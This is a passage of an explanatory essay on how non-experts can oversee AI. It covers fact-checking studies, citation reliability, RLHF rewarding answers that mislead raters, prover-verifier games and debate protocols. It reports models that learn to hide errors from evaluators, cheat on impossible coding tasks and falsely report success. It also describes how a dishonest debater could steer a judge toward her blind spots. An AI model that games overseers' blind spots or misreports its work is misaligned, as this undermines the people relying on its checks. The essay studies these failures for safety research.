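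This measure was fairly accurate, so they used it to divide the work. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote among several people was right 71.3% of the time. Dividing the work this way raised overall accuracy on the 1,918 sentences from 87.7% for the AI alone to 89.3%.

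The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Only one, showing the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised accuracy. The table compares that method with showing everything except the confidence score.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
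| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also made people less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts neither helped nor harmed the participants who saw them. Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the write-ups because they were twice as long as any other form of help.

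When people who had seen the quotations voted on the difficult sentences, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, with about 70 fewer errors than the AI made alone. This shows that people can still improve accuracy when an AI is better than they are on average.

Practice may explain part of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided participants were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. In that round, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence score made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may have inflated it slightly.

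Dividing the work by confidence leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 125 errors on sentences that no person checked, more than half of all its errors. Even perfect fact-checkers would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. The method also requires someone to measure how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and a non-expert would have to trust that measurement.

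### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld's theory can explain why quotations helped people more than reasoning did. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. An explanation that the AI made up afterwards may therefore be enough if she can confirm it, and an accurate account of the AI's reasoning may be useless if it doesn't help her check the answer.

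In their main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze, and a person has to decide whether it is right. Without an explanation, she must solve the maze herself or trust the AI. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. She can do this even if the AI is worse at mazes than she is, and she needs to solve only the mazes where its path fails.

Highlighting the text that led to an AI's answer can help a non-expert check some answers but not others. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that phrase. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight praise for the special effects. That praise may be what influenced the AI, but the review could still end by calling the film terrible. The reader would have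 to read the whole review to check, and she may not bother after seeing the highlighted praise.

Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the AI's explanation did not let people verify its answer, and people working with the AI did not beat whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. In the five where the explanation did allow verification, they did. They also did in the remaining three, but when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have added nothing.

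The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. Their theory held up in a later study by Jain and colleagues, where quotations that people could compare with a sentence helped them, while the AI's reasoning and verdicts misled them. The theory also fits the difference between Bowman and colleagues' two tests, since people could look up a quotation in the story but could not confirm the AI's statements about an exam subject they didn't know.

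Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on what the reader already knows. Checking a path through a maze requires knowing that walls block the way. The manager can confirm that a quotation appears in a court decision, but she may not know whether the quoted words are part of the ruling or a summary of the losing side's argument.

### Whether people open the sources

A citation should be a good explanation by this standard, because readers can use it to check a claim. But it works only if they open the source and the source supports the claim.

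*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and most said that they verified its answers at least some of the time, usually by searching elsewhere or looking at the sources. But when *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references, the students seldom opened a source. They clicked on about 12% of the references from ChatGPT, the highest rate for any of the nine, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. The study is small, and the chatbots date from July 2025.

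Suppose an answer has ten citations, and two of them don't support the claims they are cited for. A reader who has a 12% chance of opening each citation has about a 23% chance of opening at least one of the bad ones, and she would still have to notice that it doesn't support the claim.

Citations make an AI's answer more convincing. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested people's trust in chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even if the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent longer on their first answer if it had references, but found no evidence that they noticed when the links were invalid.

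Checking helps those who do it. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who verified the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, but still relied on it too much.

Confidence labels are a weaker substitute. In Warren and colleagues' interviews with eight users, some read a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. In an experiment with 5,151 people, confidence labels and source labels slightly changed how accurate an answer seemed, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct.

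### Whether the sources support the claims

Readers who open a source will often find that it doesn't fully support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, three models produced 4,649 citations to real records. An AI grader judged that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. A second AI grader put the last figure at 10.6%. The manager's check that each decision exists would pass all of these citations.

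Other tests have produced better results, partly because they use different questions and standards. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews tests of *deep research agents*, which search many sources and write a report. In a 2025 test, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% to 94%. In a 2026 test based on tasks from real users, the best system scored 65% for citation quality, and the heaviest penalties applied to reports on medicine and law.

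*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that AI agents' reports became less factually accurate as the agents searched more deeply, while simpler measures of the reports' citations stayed about the same. A non-expert who judges a report by whether its links work and look relevant would probably not notice the decline.

Reading every citation still doesn't reveal what the AI left out. *DeepTRACE* (2025) therefore uses two measures. *Citation accuracy* is the share of an answer's citations that support the statements they are attached to. *Citation thoroughness* is the number of accurate citations divided by the number the answer could have given from its sources. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. It could have given ten accurate citations from its sources, so its thoroughness is 4/10. A patient non-expert could estimate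 accuracy, but to estimate thoroughness she would have to compare every source with every statement.

### Answers that are cheap to check

Developers can train AI systems to give answers that are easier to check, and users can ask for such answers or design a procedure that uses them. The studies above suggest several features to look for.

The answer should include something that the overseer can test with skills she already has. The simplest case is a path through a maze, which she can check by tracing it. If the AI tells the manager that she must give 90 days' notice and that the last day to do so is 3 March, she can read the notice clause and count the days on a calendar. She can't check in a similar way whether the supplier's conduct amounts to a "material breach".

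An AI's answer should cite a specific passage for each important claim. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to its evidence and make clear how the evidence supports the claim. If the answer cites only a forty-page court decision, the manager has to find the relevant passage herself, but she can check the claim in a minute or two if the answer cites paragraph 23 and quotes the sentence beside the claim.

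People should not have to rely on the AI to reproduce the evidence accurately. Software in Jain and colleagues' study ensured that the quotations came from the web pages, so people needed to judge only whether a page was trustworthy and relevant. The company's software could do the same by copying each passage directly from the court's database. If the AI retypes the passage, the manager has to check the wording as well.

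It is also easier to check an AI's claim that something exists than its claim that nothing does. The manager can confirm "Clause 14 sets a penalty for early termination" in a minute, but to confirm "The contract contains no penalty for early termination" she has to read the whole contract and recognise a penalty under another name. Fok and Weld point out that even the maze has this problem, because a valid path proves that there is a way through, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. The manager should therefore be more careful about the conclusion that she can end the contract without penalty than about most of the statements that support it.

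When the answer is a choice between alternatives, the overseer needs to see the evidence for the ones the AI rejected. Fok and Weld imagine a maze where the task is to find the nearest of three exits. A person can check the answer by comparing the shortest paths to all three, but not by seeing only the path to the chosen exit. Fok and Weld have not tested this. For the manager, the equivalent would be a list of the court decisions that favour the supplier, with the AI's reasons for thinking they don't apply. The AI may leave some out, but the list gives her something specific to look into.

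The order in which people see the evidence and the AI's answer matters too. People in Jain and colleagues' study did best when they saw the evidence without the AI's verdict, and some of Bowman and colleagues' participants found that asking for facts first kept them from believing a false answer. The manager could read the contract's termination clause and the quoted passages, then write down what she thinks they mean before reading the AI's conclusion. If the two differ, she has a precise question for a lawyer.

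## What models learn from the approval of non-experts

If the manager's decisions to accept or reject her legal AI's analyses are collected by its developer, the developer can train the next version on them. Her mistakes then shape the analyses she will check later.

Developers commonly train language models this way and call the method *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or choose the better of two. Asking people about every output would cost too much, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that the reward model inherits the raters' weaknesses. People short of time overlook subtle errors, and they tend to approve answers that are assertive,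 long or flattering.

### How a blind spot becomes a reward

Suppose the AI produces 100 analyses. Sixty are right, 20 cite an invented court decision, and 20 rely on a real decision that a later court overturned. Managers look up every citation but don't know to check for later rulings. They reject the 20 analyses with invented decisions and approve the rest, so their catch rate is 50%.

Suppose the developer trains the AI on these verdicts, and each round of training halves the frequency of analyses that cite invented decisions, the kind managers reject, relative to the other two kinds. After five rounds, about 74 analyses in 100 are right, 25 rely on an overturned decision, and fewer than one cites an invented decision. The AI has improved, and managers approve 99% of its work instead of 80%. But they now catch only 3% of its errors, and 25 wrong analyses in 100 get past them instead of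 20, although they check as carefully as before.

The outcome is worse if the questions are too hard for the AI to get more of them right. It can then raise approval only by replacing invented decisions with overturned ones. The managers would then approve all the analyses, of which 60 would be right and 40 wrong.

If the weakness in the check stayed the same, the company could measure the catch rate once and allow for it. But training makes that measurement out of date, while the approval rate, the figure the company sees, keeps improving.

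The effect of training on raters' approval depends largely on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. If the managers missed half of the errors of each kind at random, their catch rate would also start at 50%, but both kinds of wrong analysis would win approval less often than right ones, so training would reduce both. Adding raters also helps with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not with a blind spot that all the raters share. A lack of expertise produces shared blind spots, since people who don't know that courts overturn decisions will miss that kind of error every time. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, adds limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots to the possible sources of systematic error.

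Flattery is a familiar result of training models on human approval. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on these preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

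Some developers replace part of the rating with written principles, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that the principles may also fail to capture what people want. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgment affects every stage of training, from the choice of data to the final audit, and that researchers have studied it too little. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgment, contested values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of expertise, which limits verification. They want cognitive and social scientists to help make human supervision more reliable.

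### An experiment on misleading answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at misleading people. They used two tasks for which they already had the right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote.

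The researchers trained the story model once with ratings of similar answers and once with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The table gives catch rates for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

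| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

In the first case, people misjudged 58.5% of all the answers after training, which is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain the decline, because evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones and wrote slightly more tests.

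Training removed some of the signs that people had used to spot errors. Before training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which anyone could notice. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests. The program that the model wrote for the same problem before training passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

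For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

### What a later re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the story task. The code cut each story to a small fraction of its length, so for 86 to 88% of the questions the model did not have enough text to work out the answer. The code gave the reward model none of the story, so training could reward only how persuasive an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

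They then repeated the training with full stories and a newer model that reasoned in writing before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur, so the cuts alone don't explain it.

The re-examination has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three cases and did not ask people to judge the new answers. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short. The researchers would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect on that task.

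In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. This fairly describes some raters, including non-experts who rate legal analyses, but it doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that had to answer the questions.

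The original experiment still shows that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. Their result suggests that the incentive matters less when the model can find the right answer and the reward model has the information to recognise it.

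### Training a model to be checkable

*Prover-verifier games* train a model to produce work that is easier to check. Anil and colleagues introduced them in 2021, with mathematical results and small experiments. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using primary-school mathematics problems with known answers.

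They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate. The researchers then trained a large model, the *prover*, against a small verifier in repeated rounds:

1. They train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so that it gives the right ones higher scores. In the main experiment the verifier was about a thousandth of the prover's size.
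2. They give the prover new problems, each with a randomly chosen role. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. They stop when the sneaky solutions score as highly as correct helpful ones.
4. They add the new solutions, marked right or wrong, to the training material and start again with a fresh verifier.

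In the second step, a solution that scores below the average for its problem gets a reward of −1. If it scores above the average, its reward is the difference between its score and the average when it fits the role, and the negative of that difference when it doesn't.

The sneaky prover finds wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and because the correct answers are known, the next verifier can learn from these mistakes. Ordinary RLHF lacks this step because nobody tells the raters which of the answers they approved were wrong. Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The method failed with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, which may have been too weak to check the work. It also failed with a verifier as large as the prover, possibly because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

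Kirchner and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover can then use any strategy. The game has a stable outcome exactly when the verifier can accept correct solutions from the helpful prover and reject every wrong solution. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training real models will reach that outcome.

To test whether people benefited, the researchers collected almost 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, again with a limit of 45 seconds. Over the rounds, the contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they could judge them about as well as the starting model's solutions, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility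 tax*. They suggest that the shortfall might shrink if one model solved the problem and another rewrote the solution for the reader.

The training therefore kept solutions readable as accuracy improved, but did not make them easier to check than they were at the start. The contractors differed from the manager in lacking time more than knowledge, since most adults can solve primary-school problems in a few minutes. The method also needs many questions with known answers, and such answers are hard to get for disputed legal questions.

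The same training also produces a "sneaky prover", a model that is good at hiding errors. In a pilot study with ten contractors, people found its solutions harder to judge in later rounds. But everyone saw the rounds in the same order over a month, so fatigue or practice may have affected the results. A sneaky prover could still be useful to a company that tests its overseers with planted errors.

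### When AI does the safety research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder case, in which AI agents do the research that people use to decide whether the next AI is safe. It argues that this research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the agents have no hidden aims.

Their argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly in systematic ways, such as deciding whether a model's honesty in tests shows that it will be honest in use. If developers train agents on human approval of this work, the agents will make fewer of the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining mistakes will be ones that reviewers miss. The overturned court decisions became a larger share of the legal AI's errors for the same reason.

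Bowkis and colleagues expect other difficulties. Agents may make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce more research than people can read, and some of it may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

Shared mistakes make it harder to combine results. Suppose each of ten studies has a 50% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If the studies fail independently, all ten will clear it only once in 1,024 cases. If their errors all come from the same false assumption, all ten will clear it half the time. Agents with the same training are likely to share assumptions, and so are their human reviewers.

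Scientists often correct such errors through later work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety researchers can't count on later correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

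The evidence for Bowkis and colleagues' central claim is limited. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but not that errors are concentrated where reviewers are weakest. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

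One objection is that reviewers who know that AI research contains hidden errors will give it less weight, so they would waste much of the research but wouldn't become overconfident. This is plausible, but reviewers would need to know how much to discount the work, and the share of errors caught in earlier agents' work could mislead them.

The earlier essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives more reason for hope about part of the problem. Carlsmith argues that much of this research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But experts did most of that evaluating. Carlsmith also doubts that AI assistance could enable average online workers to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics.

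Another response is to automate only the work that a test can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including flattery and deception, and used benchmarks to judge which methods worked. For each fault, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The agents had to write a description of each method before seeing its results, and an AI monitor rejected any code that did not match the description.

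This takes fallible raters out of the scoring, but people still have to choose benchmarks that measure the right thing. When agents worked to improve their score on a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over to others. Benchmarks can evidently miss things too, and using several seems to help. The approach does not cover the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, because those have no reliable benchmark.

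### Testing checkability on people

A verifier can improve without helping people. In one variant of Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the prover had no roles and earned its reward only by convincing the verifier. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy did not change significantly. This result comes from the same flawed pilot study, so it only suggests that the problem may occur.

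A better experiment would use sandwiching, as Bowman and colleagues did, on problems that participants could not solve even with plenty of time. Bowkis and colleagues recommend such tasks for testing oversight methods. They also suggest using research that is finished, so its results are known, but too recent to be in the AI's training data.

The participants would judge solutions from a model trained to be checkable and from one trained only to be correct. Both sets should contain the same proportion of wrong answers, or participants could seem better at checking one model's solutions only because that model is more accurate. The researchers should report separately how often participants reject wrong solutions and how often they reject right ones. Suppose people see 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, and at first approve 80 of the right ones and reject 60 of the wrong ones. If the new solutions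 make them more trusting, they might approve 95 of the right ones and reject 50 of the wrong ones. Their accuracy would rise from 70% to 72.5%, even though they would catch fewer errors.

Some of the wrong solutions should come from a prover trained to fool people, because a prover trained to fool the small verifier may not exploit weaknesses that only people have. If the developer later trains the model on human approval, the researchers would need to repeat the test with new participants, because the model's errors may now be in places where people don't look.

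## Debate between AIs before a lay judge

People who approve an AI's work miss errors in places they don't check. Debate gives a second AI a reason to find those errors. In the original 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two AIs argue for opposing answers, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developer rewards the winner. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so that training teaches the AIs to be honest.

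Suppose the manager's company adds a second AI to argue against her legal AI. The second AI reports that a later court overturned the decision cited on page four, and it links to the ruling. The legal AI replies that the ruling overturned a different part of the decision. The manager would not have thought to look for a later ruling, but now she can read the two paragraphs that the AIs disagree about. Whether she can tell which AI is right depends on how hard those paragraphs are to understand.

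Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it. The manager is in roughly the judge's position when she can talk only to the legal AI.

### Checking one step out of a million

Much of the interest in debate comes from theorems about how little a judge may need to check. These theorems build on *cross-examination*, an idea from a team at OpenAI. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's search in the second half of 2019 for ways to get correct answers from experts when the evaluators are not experts. According to AISI, dishonest debaters in the team's experiments could win by using ambiguous language. Cross-examination lets a debater question a saved copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate, which makes it harder for the opponent to change what it meant by a word.

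Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, use a stricter version for computations. They treat a computation as a circuit made of *gates*. Each gate takes two bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1) and produces one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The debate has three steps:

1. Alice, the first AI, writes down the output of every gate, ending with the answer.
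2. Bob, the second AI, points to one gate whose output, he claims, does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, looks up the two inputs and the output that Alice wrote down, and applies the rule. If Alice broke the rule, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

If Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 produced 1, the judge can see the error without knowing what the circuit is for. If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one gate must contain such an error, because correct steps from the correct inputs lead to the correct answer. If she recorded every step correctly, Bob has no error to show the judge.

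The paper measures the judge's work by the number of bits she must read, and proves that log₂(*size*) + 3 bits are enough, where *size* is the number of gates. In a circuit of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) gates, the number identifying one gate takes 20 bits to write. The judge reads those 20 bits, the gate's two inputs and its output, for a total of 23 bits. Reading Alice's whole record at one bit a second would take the judge twelve days. Doubling the size of the circuit adds one bit to the judge's work.

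Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to every problem that an efficient debate can decide. These include problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory but only after an impractically long time. The number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. This number can't be much smaller, because if the answer depends on all *n* input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and letting her choose at random what to read barely lowers this minimum.

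The judge in this theorem needs to know the procedure and the rule for one gate, but almost nothing about the work as a whole. But the theorem assumes that she never makes a mistake and that she also has a correct plan of the circuit, which shows her which gates feed the disputed one. It also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the error. Somebody must also have turned the question into a circuit, which is possible for a tax calculation but not for the manager's legal question. The paper leaves open what happens when debaters have limited computing power or when a step calls for human values, and whether debates between real language models would need as little checking.

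### When the judge is wrong

In cross-examination, the verdict depends on the judge's decision about one disputed step. If the judge gets that step wrong 20% of the time, the verdict is wrong 20% of the time, even if the honest debater makes no mistakes.

Adding judges helps if their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is wrong when exactly two of them err or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

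If each judge is wrong in 20% of disputes and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three judges is wrong 10.4% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 5.8% of the time. If all the judges make the same mistakes, a majority is wrong 20% of the time no matter how many there are. Real judges probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a shared misunderstanding misleads all of them in 10% of disputes, and independent mistakes bring each judge's total error rate to 20%. A majority of three would then be wrong about 13% of the time, and adding judges could not bring that below 10%.

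A low average error rate also makes the judge look more reliable than she is, because the debaters choose which step she sees. Suppose she would misjudge one step in a thousand, always the same ones. In a circuit of 1,048,576 gates, that is about 1,049 steps. A dishonest debater who knew where they were could steer every debate to one of them, and the judge would decide every debate wrongly despite being right about 99.9% of steps. Such consistent errors are unlikely with AND gates, because the judge can check a four-row table. They are more plausible when she has to decide whether a passage supports a sentence.

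People make systematic mistakes when they judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical style shifted the verdicts of 369 people by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power also hides the problem that a real debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Elizabeth Barnes called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020, after it came up in debates between people about physics questions.

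Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem of obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is actually the product of two secret primes. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. He would have to factor the number to know which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. He picks a range, Alice divides it into smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. By the end he has almost certainly guessed wrong, and the judge sees Alice defend a true claim about a tiny range.

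Bob could tell the judge that the argument contains a mistake he can't find, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks one step at random has a one in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake, so she usually can't tell the flawed argument from a correct one.

One answer is to make Alice write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, as she does with the gates. A Bob with limited computing power can then go through it and find the error. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that is short in the form an AI uses can be too long for the AI to feasibly write out in a form people can judge. Writing out every step would also lose one of the advantages of debate, that the AIs can go straight to the point in dispute. In an example from the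 2025 paper, one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. Their argument narrows from the whole change to one function, then to one line that uses a library of existing code, and finally to which version of that library is installed. A person can look that up without reading the rest of the program.

### Making the prover find the mistake

The 2025 paper proposes *prover-estimator debate*, which keeps this narrowing but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she was right about the direction.

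Suppose one of the ten parts of Alice's false argument is wrong, and neither AI knows which. Bob can be certain that the conclusion is false and still give each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a part, which is probably true, so Bob was off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten parts again in the next round, he will be off by about one point. She earns very little because she can't show that any of his doubts were unreasonable. The 2025 paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that keep Alice's average gains low, using a limited amount of computing beyond what Alice uses.

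This protection makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If her argument depends on every one of many uncertain claims, Bob can defeat it by casting a little doubt on each. The theorem therefore guarantees that she can win only if she has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If the only arguments for a true conclusion are unstable, the judge will reject it. In the terms used for other checks, the protocol has a higher catch rate but more false alarms. It also protects the judge only on average across many questions, so it may fail on a particular one.

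*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this last limitation for the same kinds of problem. In its protocol, Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her claims at random, with important claims more likely to be picked. In the paper's example, a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it. If Alice says that two-thirds of the papers do, and in fact at most half do, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from her two-thirds and has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of picking a misreported one. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could change the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject her argument as too sensitive.

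The one in four chance applies at each level, so in a debate with three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 4³ = 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom. It takes 293 debates to make the chance of catching a lie 99%. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so that is 293 judgments, compared with 99³ = 970,299 to check everything. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can only use human judgment by asking for more of it.

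All of this again assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. If she wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time, so a single loss would not prove dishonesty. The judge could allow Alice a few losses, but would then need many more debates to tell an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

The requirement of stability may also exclude much of the manager's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention legal arguments among those that should be stable, because they combine many pieces of uncertain evidence. This is true of some legal questions, such as whether the supplier's deliveries were usually late. But the right to end a contract often depends on a chain of conditions, such as a breach, a valid notice, a chance to fix the breach and no waiver, and the conclusion fails if any one of them does. If exactly one of ten conditions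 is false, Bob has a one in ten chance of guessing which, and his chance falls as the chain gets longer.

The theory is still changing. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem of their 2025 paper, which had rested on a faulty definition of stability. AISI's 2025 research agenda called for tests of prover-estimator debate with people, which nobody had run at the time.

### Early experiments with people

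Experiments with human judges have used much simpler debates, in which two sides take turns and a person decides who is right. The account of the early experiments here comes mainly from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, two studies led by Alicia Parrish found that one or two rounds of argument did not help people answer hard questions about a long story they could not read in full.

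Results improved when the debaters could read the story and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that people judged more accurately after this kind of debate than after a consultancy. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models, again with the text hidden from the judges, helped both people and weaker AI judges. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as supporters of debate would hope.

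When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can easily share what they know by quoting the sentence that settles the question. In some of these experiments, the judge also knew that the quotations were genuine. This resembles the help that worked best in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, where people saw quotations without a verdict. The manager, by contrast, can read the contract and every court decision but doesn't understand them well enough.

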